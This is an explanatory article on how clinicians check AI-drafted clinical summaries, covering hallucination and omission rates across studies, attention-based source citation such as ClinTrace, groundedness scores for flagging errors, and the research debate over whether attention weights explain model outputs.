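# Clinician review of AI-written clinical summaries: attention displays, source links, error flags and editable drafts

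## What AI-written clinical summaries contain and what a reviewer must check

A clinical summary condenses a consultation, a hospital stay or years of notes into a text that another clinician can act on. Clinicians used to write all of these summaries themselves, but large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text how to continue a passage, now draft many of them. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) lists tools from the records company Epic, from Stanford and from Penn Medicine. The software drafts the summary from a source record, meaning the notes, transcript, results or report being summarized. A clinician should check the draft before anyone relies on it. For most kinds of summary, the clinician then formally approves the text, a step called sign-off, and it enters the record under that clinician's name.

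### Four kinds of summary

How hard the check is depends a good deal on whether the reviewer already knows the patient.

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the visit note. The clinician reviewing the draft was present, and can compare it with a fresh memory of the visit. *For the record*, a review of these tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that drafting also takes judgment, to select what is relevant and decide what can safely be left out. Some errors are easy to spot for anyone who was present. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists describe a draft in which the stomach drug pantoprazole had become *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care. Another draft included advice to continue chemotherapy, after the patient had described a history of cancer.

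A hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that narrates what happened during an admission. Its reviewer usually knows the patient, but often from only part of the stay, because shifts change and teams hand over. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* cites these handoffs as one reason hospital courses have grown long and inaccurate even when people write them. The source record is also too long to remember in full. The 5,000 admissions that Lin and colleagues assembled contain 2.9 million sentences, about 580 per admission.

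Digests of long records serve readers who may never have met the patient, such as emergency physicians. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes their purpose as easing the mental load of piecing together a record that spans years. Checking a digest against the whole record defeats that purpose, because a reader who has gone through the record no longer needs the digest. Clinicians may also not be required to sign off on the digest. At Stanford, clinicians can ask a chat tool called ChatEHR to summarise a chart, and the training video stresses that they must verify the output before basing decisions on it (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026, *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*).

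The radiology impression is the short conclusion at the end of an imaging report, which a model can draft from the longer list of findings above it. The radiologist has the images but often knows the patient only through the referral. An obvious check is whether the draft names the correct side of the body. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reported a 23–25% rate of invented content when small open models did a similar task, summarising reports of clot removal in stroke patients. Naming the wrong side of the body accounted for 45% of the invented content.

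### An invented patient

A small made-up case shows what the reviewer is up against. The source record has four sentences, and the draft has four as well.

| Source record | Draft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Known MS, valve area 1.2 cm² | History of multiple sclerosis. | Wrong disease |
| (no chest X-ray) | Chest X-ray normal. | Invented finding |
| Apixaban 5 mg twice daily started | Started apixaban 5 mg twice daily. | Correct |
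| Penicillin allergy, rash | Allergic to penicillin (rash). | Correct |
| Repeat potassium in one week | (nothing) | Lost test |

MS here means mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. A doctor could tell this from the valve area, but the draft omits it. A cardiologist who has treated this patient would immediately question "multiple sclerosis", but a reader new to the case might well not. Nothing in the draft would remind either of them of the potassium test.

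### How a model writes a draft

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model receives the instructions, the source record and the draft so far as one sequence of tokens, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence, and the process repeats.

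Attention lets the model draw on earlier tokens. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers, each containing several units called heads. At the current position, a head assigns every token so far a share, called an attention weight. The weights add up to one, and the head mixes in information from the tokens in those proportions. If one head puts a weight of 0.4 on "apixaban" in the source record at one point in the draft's third sentence, then 40% of what that head mixes in at that point comes from the position of "apixaban". Other heads, in the same layer and in other layers, spread their weights differently. A large model can have thousands of heads, and so thousands of weights for each pair of tokens, which any highlight on the source record has to summarize in some way.

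This procedure never compares a finished sentence with the record. The model's earlier words are also input, so once it has written "multiple" after "History of", "sclerosis" is very likely to follow, whatever the valve area was. Omissions are harder to notice. The model never wrote a sentence about potassium, so the draft has no token for it whose attention weights a reviewer could look up.

### Unsupported statements, inaccuracies and omissions

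An unsupported statement is one that the source record does not back. Most authors call it a hallucination, but they define that term differently. Shah and colleagues use "unsupported claim" for both a hallucination, which has no basis in the source text, and an inaccuracy, which contradicts it. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction and classes an error as an inaccuracy if the correct value appears in the original note. By that test, the normal chest X-ray is a hallucination and multiple sclerosis is an inaccuracy. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) counts both as hallucinations, and 30% of the hallucinations it reports are "negations", in which the draft denies something that was said.

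Inferences are hard for a reviewer to judge. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, a model summarised a call about a patient with cirrhosis and an altered mental state. It added hepatic encephalopathy, the diagnosis that commonly links the two, though neither physician had mentioned it. The raters labelled such additions hallucinations but did not report them as inaccurate. The summaries also sometimes recorded a drug as given when the referring physician had only considered it or had it ready, which seems much more dangerous.

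An omission is clinically important content of the source record that is missing from the draft. Every summary leaves something out, so reviewers must judge which missing content is important. In the study by Williams and colleagues, reviewers' initial ratings agreed less often on omissions (91.9%) than on hallucinations (93.6%) or inaccuracies (95.8%). Omissions are also harder to look for. A reviewer can check each statement in the draft against the record, but as Lin and colleagues note, there is no fixed list of what is absent. An omission can also make a true sentence misleading. In a Stanford trial of drafted hospital courses, one draft correctly reported a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the patient had already finished treatment and was taking the tablets preventively for an unrelated condition. A physician rated the draft as likely to cause moderate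 harm, although independent reviewers later saw no risk (Stanford University, 2026).

### How often the errors occur

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models and tasks, but much of it comes from what the researchers counted. In another evaluation, *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected physicians' comments on summaries from Epic's tool.

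| Study | Drafts | Unit | Unsupported or inaccurate | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 450 visit notes, mock consultations | Sentences | 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) |
| Williams and colleagues | 100 emergency summaries by GPT-4 | Summaries with at least one error | 42% hallucination, 10% inaccuracy | 47% |
| Stanford University | 100 hospital courses | Summaries with at least one error | 2% hallucination, 20% inaccuracy | 25% |
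| Lin and colleagues | 25 hospital courses by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Errors per summary | Not counted | 5.6 |
| Shah and colleagues | ChatEHR summaries | Errors per summary | 0.73 hallucinations, 1.60 inaccuracies | Not counted |
| Kahl and colleagues | 147 digests by GPT-4 | Physicians' comments | 5 | 46 |

The rates in the top two rows, 1.47% and 42%, differ mostly because they use different units. Both teams tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Asgari and colleagues found 191 unsupported sentences in 450 notes, or 0.42 per note. Williams and colleagues sorted their reviewers' comments into 48 hallucinations and 10 inaccuracies in 100 summaries, or 0.58 per summary. Counted per document, the rates differ by a factor of less than 1.5, compared with nearly 30 for the original percentages.

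The order reverses for omissions, with 3.8 omitted sentences per note in the mock consultations and 0.64 omissions per emergency summary. The biggest factor here is probably how relevant a missing detail had to be to count as an omission. Asgari and colleagues classed 83% of the omissions in the mock consultations as minor, meaning they would not change diagnosis or management. The 286 major ones also come to 0.64 per note, though such an exact match must be partly luck.

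Neither set of figures is the error rate of a product. The notes of Asgari and colleagues come from 18 different set-ups, each run on 25 transcripts. One set-up, which first broke the transcript into separate facts, produced 54 hallucinations in its 25 notes. One of the best produced three, with no major omissions. In another, clinicians wrote the notes themselves, and these contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes but fewer omissions. Asgari and colleagues all worked for Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe, and the baseline prompts came from its product.

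Only 33% of the emergency summaries were free of error, but that figure somewhat understates GPT-4's performance. The hospital had removed identifying details from the notes, and in 15 cases GPT-4 filled in a resulting gap. In other cases it added standard advice on follow-up or when to return, which was often appropriate but absent from the note. Excluding these two groups, 47% of the summaries were free of error. However, the task was easy by hospital standards, because each summary condensed a single note of about 800 words.

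The two studies also differ on which errors are worse. Asgari and colleagues rated 44% of hallucinations as major but only 17% of omissions. In the emergency summaries, hallucinations had the lowest average potential for harm (0.42 on a scale from 0 to 7), while omissions scored 0.67. Some of those hallucinations were harmless filler, which may partly explain the difference. Despite their low average, the most dangerous error was a hallucination, in which GPT-4 filled a gap with vertigo "likely due to a stroke" for a patient who had a migraine. Both teams found hallucinations concentrated in the plan, which sets out what the next clinician should do.

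The 2026 figures come from more realistic settings, and they depend heavily on who checked the summaries and how. In the Stanford trial, 25% of the rated hospital courses had omissions. The physicians in the trial were the attending hospitalists (epocrates), who received the drafts overnight and could use, edit or ignore them. They gave feedback on 100 of the 1,274 drafts that TechTarget reports. Lin and colleagues, working with similar records, found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary. They used software to pick out likely omissions, showed two clinicians up to ten per summary, and counted any that either clinician confirmed. The true rate for a given tool could be far from both numbers, but a low count from busy users is weak evidence that little is missing.

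The figures for digests also need careful interpretation. Shah and colleagues split each digest into single facts and searched the record for support. This method cannot detect omissions because it checks only what the digest contains. Kahl and colleagues counted voluntary comments from ten physicians on the output of a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could process only a few notes at a time. In one of the five hallucinations they counted, the digest graded the narrowing of an aortic valve as moderate when the cardiology note had graded it as severe.

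Omissions outnumber unsupported statements in most of these counts. An exception is *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, which reports 19 hallucinations and one omission in summaries from a Japanese hospital. The balance may depend partly on the length of the draft. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* found that longer draft notes omitted less, but contained somewhat more false content and took longer to review.

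Auditors in Ontario ran simulated consultations through 20 AI scribes that the province had approved for purchase. Nine scribes fabricated content and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* reports that 17 missed details about mental health. Because the auditors counted products rather than notes, these results show how widespread the faults are among vendors but not how many of a clinician's notes will contain errors.

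### What "explainable" can mean

Because errors are this common, developers have good reason to show the reviewer more than the draft. Tools that do this are usually called "explainable", a term that covers answers to three different questions.

A summary can point to the correct source passage for a statement even when the statement is wrong. For example, the source of "History of multiple sclerosis" may be "Known MS, valve area 1.2 cm²", where the valve area indicates that MS means mitral stenosis. To catch the error, a reviewer has to read the passage rather than just confirm that one exists.

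An explanation of why the model wrote a statement is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the statement, but an unfaithful explanation can still look plausible. The model may have expanded "MS" to multiple sclerosis because that meaning was more common in its training text, and it may have added a normal chest X-ray because discharge summaries so often include one. Both explanations are guesses, and nothing in the draft could confirm them.

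How far a reviewer should rely on a statement in the summary depends on whether it is true, which the source record alone can't settle. A statement missing from the record may still be true, for example if the patient had a normal X-ray at another hospital. A statement can also match what the scribe heard in English but be false because the interpreter misreported the patient. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found that in simulated visits with an interpreter, one scribe carried 11 of the interpreter's 20 errors into the note and another carried 12.

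A reader can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another, especially a reader already inclined to trust the draft. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Highlighting "MS" next to "multiple sclerosis" could reinforce this bias as easily as correct it.

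## How attention weights become highlights on the source record

An attention display colours the source record according to how much weight the model gave each part of it while writing the draft. A transformer already computes these weights in order to write, but the designers of every display must choose which of the thousands of weights to combine and which to leave out.

### The attention formula

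Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and gave the formula for the weights in a single head:

weights = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

For each token, the head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Q is a table of all the queries, with one row per token, and K is the same for the keys. The raised T swaps K's rows and columns, so that QKᵀ holds one score for every pair of tokens. To get a score, the head multiplies one token's query by the other's key, number by number, and adds up the results. The length of each query and key is d, which was 64 in the original model. Softmax turns each row of scores into shares that add up to one, by raising e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results in that row. The head then uses these shares as weights to average the values.

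Suppose d is 4 and the model has just written "Started" in the invented patient's draft. For simplicity, let the record contain only three tokens, "apixaban", "penicillin" and "potassium", with scores of 6, 2 and 2. Dividing by √4 gives 3, 1 and 1, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Without the division, "apixaban" would get a weight of about 0.96. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because scores tend to grow with d, and they suspected that very large scores make training harder.

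A model writing a draft can only use tokens that already exist, so the software sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the row of weights for each token a probability vector. For a token in the draft, this row covers the instructions, the source record and the draft so far, but a display over the record shows only the weights on the record. If those add up to 5% of the total, stretching them to fill the colour range gives the same picture as if the record had received all the weight.

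### Earlier heat maps

Researchers drew attention displays before transformers existed. Rush, Chopra and Weston (2015), in *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization*, trained a network to write headlines and illustrated it with a heat map. The input words ran down one side and the headline words along the top, and each column showed the weights the network gave to the input words when generating one headline word. Summarisers of this period typically had an encoder, which turned the input into numbers, and a decoder, which wrote the output. One set of attention weights connected the two, so the weights could be displayed without averaging.

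In some of these networks, attention directly affected the wording. *Learning to Summarize Radiology Findings* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that drafted radiology impressions by either picking each word from its vocabulary or copying it from the findings. When the network copied, the attention weights were the probabilities of choosing each word in the findings. If it copied with probability 0.8 and put half its attention weight on "effusion", copying alone gave "effusion" a 40% chance of coming next. A highlight based on these weights would have shown how likely the network was to choose that word when copying, a meaning it doesn't have in a transformer without a copying mechanism.

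But copying did not prevent errors. A standard network of this type, which Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, wrote "normal right ankle" about a left ankle. The findings did not mention a side, so no highlight on them could have exposed the mistake. In *Dr. Summarize*, Joshi, Katariya and colleagues (2020) found that their network copied less after training on chats between doctors and patients. Its average probability of picking a word from its vocabulary instead of copying rose from 0.2 to 0.4. They added a penalty to encourage copying, because a network that relies on its own vocabulary can invent medical facts.

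Kanwal and Rizzo (2021), in *Attention-based Clinical Note Summarization*, put a heat map on hospital discharge notes. Their software selects existing sentences instead of writing new ones. They trained a transformer to predict diagnosis codes, scored each sentence using the weights from one attention head in the last layer, and kept the sentences that scored above the note's average. The raw scores varied too little to make a good heat map, so Kanwal and Rizzo stretched them to follow a bell curve. This preserves the sentences' ranking but not the gaps between their scores, so a bright red sentence may have received barely more weight than a pale one. They expected the display to save clinicians time, but they measured how closely word frequencies in the summaries matched those in the notes.

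By 2022, attention in summarisers had a poor reputation. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) describes it as often blurred and badly aligned with the source.

### ClinTrace step by step

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cite-While-You-Generate*, tried to get usable citations out of these blurred weights by averaging them and counting votes. Most of the team works for Oracle Health AI, part of a company that sells hospital record software. Their method, which the current version of the paper calls ClinTrace, needs no extra training:

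1. Split the source record into sentences and note which sentence each token belongs to.
2. Let the model write the draft, and save the attention weights from each draft token to each source token.
3. Average the weights over all layers and heads, which leaves one weight for each pair of tokens.
4. Assign each draft token to the source sentence it attends to most.
5. For each draft sentence, cite every source sentence that received at least a share τ (tau) of the draft sentence's tokens.
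6. Compute a groundedness score for each draft sentence and flag the sentences that score low.

Averaging over all heads removes the need to pick one, as Kanwal and Rizzo had to. Yan and colleagues argue that any single head can be unstable. But averaging gives a head that happens to carry the relevant fact no more weight than any of the hundreds that don't.

Step 4 is sensitive to the number of source tokens used. In the first version of the paper, the software chose the source sentence by a vote among the three source tokens with the highest weights. When Yan and colleagues used only the highest-weighted token, citation quality fell from 76 to about 13 on a scale of 100. The lower score was the same with τ at 0.1 and 0.3, which suggests that nearly every draft token was being matched to the same source sentence. Transformers often put a large weight on one uninformative token, such as the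 first word or a punctuation mark, which would produce this pattern. With three tokens, the other two can still determine which sentence is chosen.

To illustrate the threshold in step 5, suppose that "Started apixaban 5 mg twice daily" has ten tokens. The software assigns seven to the source sentence about apixaban, two to the sentence about repeating the potassium test and one to the sentence about the penicillin allergy.

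| Source sentence | Tokens | Share | Cited at τ = 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban 5 mg twice daily started | 7 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Repeat potassium in one week | 2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Penicillin allergy, rash | 1 | 0.1 | No |

The draft sentence gets two citations, and the one to potassium is irrelevant. Raising τ to 0.3 would remove it, but a higher threshold also drops sources that contributed something short and important, such as a dose. Each token counts towards only one source, so the shares add up to one and a sentence can have at most 1/τ citations, or five at τ = 0.2. In a hospital course, one sentence may condense many notes. If it drew equally on ten of them, each would have a share of 0.1 and the sentence would have no citations.

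Short records have the opposite problem, which is that unsupported draft sentences can get citations. The invented patient's record has only four sentences, so at least one of them must receive at least a quarter of the tokens in any draft sentence. The draft sentence "Chest X-ray normal" is therefore certain to get a citation, even though the record doesn't mention an X-ray.

The groundedness score, which is meant to help here, measures how concentrated a draft sentence's attention is on particular source passages. It is high when most of the weight falls on one passage and low when the weight is spread thinly over the record. The score could plausibly help with the chest X-ray, since the model would have had no obvious passage to draw on. It is much less promising for "History of multiple sclerosis", which could score high because the model's attention was concentrated on "Known MS". A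 correct sentence that combines information from six notes might score low. Omissions get no score because the measure applies only to sentences in the draft.

Yan and colleagues also tried to cite images that accompany a consultation. One variant measures the attention weight on the image's tokens and gives the image citation to the draft sentence with the highest average, so exactly one sentence gets the citation even if the image influenced several or none. In the other variant, the model first describes the image in one sentence, which replaces the image in the source. The model then writes the draft without seeing the image, so a citation labelled as the image leads to text the model wrote. In tests with Qwen2.5-VL, reported in the paper's first version, the two variants placed the image citation correctly 75% and 78% of the time. A simpler method that ignores attention was correct 77%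 of the time.

### How well the citations match

The current version reports tests on 3,265 samples, split almost evenly between radiology reports and doctor–patient dialogues. Yan and colleagues used two open models, Qwen3-8B, which is general-purpose, and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, which is specialised for medicine. They scored the citations with F1, which combines precision, the share of citations that are correct, with recall, the share of correct sources that the citations include:

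F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the apixaban example, one of the two citations is correct and no correct source is missing, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. Yan and colleagues report F1 on a scale of 100, where this would be 67. For text citations, the two models scored 92 and 97 on radiology reports, and 88 and 94 on dialogues.

These scores are high, but "correct" here means that the citations matched those chosen by another language model. Yan and colleagues had no citations from clinicians to compare with, so they used a language model to match each draft sentence with its sources. In the first version, the prompt told this model to go by "semantic similarity and information content" and to name one or more source sentences for each draft sentence, which gave it no way to mark a sentence as having no source. If a draft includes an invented normal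 chest X-ray, the model still has to name a source, and a method that cites the same one is scored as fully correct. A high F1 is decent evidence that ClinTrace points to passages on the right subject, which would save a reviewer some searching, but it is very little evidence that those passages support the draft.

No clinician used the display, so how much searching it would save is also unknown. The test material may have been easier than real records, because picking the right sentence out of a dozen is much easier than picking it out of hundreds. For the first version, Yan and colleagues chose radiology reports with at least nine sentences of findings, while the hospital admissions that Lin and colleagues assembled average about 580 sentences.

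The first version also gives reason to doubt that attention is needed for this job. It compared attention with two alternatives on 256 text-only samples. One was embedding similarity. A small separate network called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the software cites the source sentences whose embeddings are most similar to that of the draft sentence. The other alternative was to ask the model itself to name its sources. Exact match is the percentage of cases in which a method cited exactly the sources the judge had named.

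| Model | Method | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Attention | 76.3 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Embedding similarity | 72.1 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Model names its sources | 40.1 | 27.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Attention | 62.3 | 23.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Embedding similarity | 63.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Model names its sources | 42.6 | 23.5 |

Attention scored about four points higher in F1 than embedding similarity with one model and slightly lower with the other. Its advantage in exact match was considerably larger, which could matter to a reviewer, who would see fewer stray or missing citations. Yan and colleagues chose the threshold and the number of votes by trying 28 settings on the same 256 samples, which slightly inflates the result. They gave the embedding method a similar benefit by reporting only its best threshold. With three votes, attention kept its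 lead in F1 at every threshold they tried between 0.10 and 0.26, so the exact choice was not critical.

In the current version, ClinTrace's lead over embeddings is much larger. Newer models may explain some of the increase, but the comparison also changed. This version compares ClinTrace's citations with embeddings from the models' input processors and from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Neither seems a strong choice for matching clinical sentences. The citation test no longer includes Sentence-BERT, which had roughly the same F1 as attention. Until someone compares the newer models with Sentence-BERT, the smaller lead in the first version is probably the safer estimate.

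### Whether the score finds unsupported statements

Yan and colleagues do use Sentence-BERT in the current version, but to test how well the groundedness score separates supported from unsupported sentences. They measured this with AUROC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones as the alarm threshold changes. AUROC equals the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a randomly chosen supported one. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

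The groundedness score reached 0.59 with Qwen3-8B, which is close to guessing, and 0.77 with HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, which is useful. But embedding similarity detected hallucinations as well or better, and it needs only the text of the record and the draft. Attention weights seem to add little to hallucination detection, at least in the form of this score.

The paper also tests a more drastic use of the score, which is to withhold the weakest sentences from the reader altogether. Withholding the least-grounded 20% raised the share of supported content from 61.7% to 72.6%. If both percentages count sentences, it is possible to work out what happened to a batch of 100:

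| | Supported | Not fully supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before withholding | 61.7 | 38.3 | 100 |
| Withheld | 3.6 | 16.4 | 20 |
| Shown to the reader | 58.1 | 21.9 | 80 |

About four in five of the withheld sentences were faulty, much better than chance. But the reader still sees more than half of the faulty sentences, and they make up about 27% of the sentences shown. The gain would be smaller with a weaker detector. A score with an AUROC of 0.59 would normally raise the supported share from the same 61.7% to at most about 67%.

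Some of the faulty sentences are partially supported, so withholding them is riskier than it appears from the table. If a sentence has the right drug but the wrong dose, hiding it removes the drug as well as the error. A reviewer who sees the wrong dose can correct it, but may never notice that a drug is missing. Showing the sentence with a flag seems safer, although a groundedness score is not a calibrated probability of error.

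The result also depends on how many errors the drafts contain. In the mock consultations of Asgari and colleagues, only 1.47% of note sentences were unsupported. If the score worked equally well there, flagging 43% of faulty sentences and 6% of good ones, as in the table, it would flag six or seven sentences in every hundred, and roughly nine in ten of those would be good. A detector that performs respectably on a small model's error-prone drafts could therefore mostly waste a reviewer's time on a better model's drafts.

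### Medical and general models

The experiment doesn't show that a hospital should choose a medical model, even though the score worked better with HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. That model builds on Qwen2.5-VL, which is older than Qwen3-8B, so the two differ in more than their medical training. Also, AUROC measures how easy a model's errors are to detect, so a model with a high AUROC can still make many errors.

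Other evidence suggests that medical models hallucinate more often than general-purpose ones. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) found that a typical general-purpose model gave hallucination-free answers 76.6% of the time, against 51.3% for a typical medical-specialised one. MedGemma, Google's open medical model, ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%. Part of the gap may reflect the models' age and size. The medical models tested included MedAlpaca-13B, which builds on an early Llama model, while the general ones included OpenAI's o1-preview and Google's Gemini 2.0.

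*Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) compares general models with medical models of the same size. It pairs LLaVA-1.5 with LLaVA-Med at 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and Qwen3-VL with MedGemma at 4 billion. The general model did better in both pairs for every type of medical image.

Neither benchmark involves summarising a patient's record. Kim and colleagues' tests include recognising nonsensical medical questions and recalling a paper's title from its index number, and a model could fail these while still sticking closely to a record it is given. The case against medical models is therefore only suggestive for clinical summaries. A hospital would need to compare candidate models on its own records, measuring both how many errors each model makes and how well the score detects them.

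### Access to the model

ClinTrace collects attention weights as the model writes, so it only works for someone who can run the model or whose provider supplies the weights. Even someone who runs the model may not be able to collect them, because many systems save memory by using fast attention methods that never store the full table of weights. The algorithm that Yan and colleagues published switches to a simpler, slower method that stores the full table.

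Memory becomes a serious constraint for long records. With a record of 10,000 tokens, a draft of 500 tokens and a model with 1,000 heads in total, there are 5 billion weights from the draft to the record, which take up 10 gigabytes at two bytes each. Weights between the record's own tokens, which the display doesn't need, would take up to 200 gigabytes more. The software can avoid most of this memory use by averaging the draft-to-record weights as it computes them and discarding everything else, but developers have to build that into the system that serves the model.

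Hospitals often reach a model only through an API, which sends text to a company's servers and returns the model's answer, generally without attention weights. ClinTrace therefore cannot be used with models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote many of the drafts in the published error counts. Yan and colleagues' description of their method as model-agnostic holds only for models whose internals are open to whoever runs the software.

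The company behind the API could compute the citations itself and return them with the draft. If it doesn't, a hospital could run the finished draft through an open model and collect that model's attention weights. But because that model did not write the draft, this would amount to another way of matching similar sentences, which embedding similarity already does with less computation. The hospital could also ask the original model to name its sources. That approach did poorly in the first version's tests, though those used models of only about 7 billion parameters.

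A hospital that wants attention-based citations under its own control therefore has to run an open model, which may write worse drafts. In the withholding test, more than a third of the content was not fully supported before any was removed based on the score.

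## Whether attention shows why the model wrote a sentence

A highlight on the source record suggests that the model wrote a sentence because of the highlighted passage. This can be false even if the passage is the right one to read, in which case the highlight is a plausible explanation but not one that is faithful to the model's computation. To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers usually change something it marks as important and check whether the output changes.

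### The dispute of 2019

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested networks that assign a label to a text. Two of the tasks used discharge summaries from MIMIC, a public collection of hospital records. The network had to recognise summaries with the billing code for diabetes in one task and tell acute from chronic anaemia in the other. The main network had a recurrent encoder, an older design that reads the words in sequence and mixes information from the whole text into each position. The network then combined the positions using one set of attention weights.

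Jain and Wallace first checked whether attention agreed with other measures of a word's importance. One was how far the prediction moved when the word was deleted. Another was the gradient, which estimates the effect of a tiny change to the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau between attention and deletion averaged 0.38 to 0.44 on the MIMIC tasks. Ignoring ties, 0.44 means that the two rankings put 72% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Irrelevant words may have added noise, but deletion and gradients generally agreed better with each other than with attention.

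Jain and Wallace then changed the weights and left the rest of the network alone. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction, even when one word had originally received a large weight. They also searched for adversarial weights, as different as possible from the originals, that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. In a negative film review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste" and the adversarial ones on "was", but the prediction was the same. When the network predicted diabetes, however, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words were enough to indicate the diagnosis.

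These experiments show that the prediction doesn't depend on one particular heat map, so the map alone can't establish that "waste" made the network classify the review as negative. The original weights may still have affected the prediction.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention. They ignored how the network had processed the words beforehand and tested only whether the weights showed what mattered to the final step. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. In networks that attended to whole sentences, the decision changed for only about 9% to 14% of texts. Zeroing a random weight changed it even less often, so the weights were somewhat informative.

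Serrano and Smith also removed items from the top of a ranking until the decision changed. Ranking by gradient usually required fewer removals than ranking by attention. For every network with an encoder, gradients required fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention did. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance. The changes were rare partly because texts repeat information. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to support the decision.

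Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the adversarial attention weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from the text, but Jain and Wallace had picked new ones for each text separately, without showing that any network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a network to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights. They succeeded, although these weights differed less from the original's than those Jain and Wallace had found.

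In another test, they gave different sets of weights to a much simpler network that looks at each word in isolation. The table shows its F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| From the adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 |

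The original weights performed clearly better than the adversarial ones on diabetes, so they are far from arbitrary. The two performed equally well on anaemia, perhaps because the adversarial weights were closer to the originals there. But this test shows which words are informative about the diagnosis, and the first network's predictions might still have depended on something else. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can offer a plausible explanation, and that their adversarial networks are a reason for caution for anyone looking for the one faithful explanation.

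*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) questioned even the trained adversary. The adversary has to copy the original model's mistakes, which pushes it towards similar attention weights and limits the search for different ones. Unless researchers know which explanations are plausible for a text, they also can't tell whether a very different set of weights is misleading or just another good explanation.

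None of the three 2019 papers tested a large model that writes text. Serrano and Smith warned that their test would not transfer directly to such models, since removing almost any attention weights might change the next word. Their results are a reason to doubt attention displays on clinical drafts, but the argument against those displays has to be based on how newer models work.

### Why attention can mislead in a large model

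Mixing is a bigger problem in a large decoder than in the networks of 2019. Each layer moves information between positions before the next layer attends to them. After several layers, the numbers stored at "started" may encode much of "Apixaban 5 mg twice daily started", along with traces of earlier notes. A head that attends to "started" could be retrieving the drug, the dose or something from another page, and the display would colour the same word in each case.

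The older experiments suggest that attention is a much worse guide to which words influenced the output when a network mixes information between words, as a modern decoder does in dozens of layers. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processed each word separately, the average tau between attention and gradients on the anaemia task rose from about 0.42 to 0.81. Serrano and Smith likewise found attention about as good a guide as gradients, or better, in networks without an encoder.

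Another problem is that some uninformative tokens, known as attention sinks, attract a large weight. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), the first token often receives most of a head's attention, which seems to help the model by slowing the mixing of information. Softmax contributes to sinks because it forces the weights to add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to fetch must still put its weight somewhere. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports sinks even in random sequences of tokens, but not in models of up to a billion parameters whose attention weights didn't have to add up to one.

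A sink adds very little to a head's output because the value stored there is small. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a sink whose value has size 0.01, and a weight of 0.1 on "apixaban", whose value has size 1. The contributions are 0.009 and 0.1, so "apixaban" supplies over 90% of the output, even though the heat map would show 90% of the weight on the sink.

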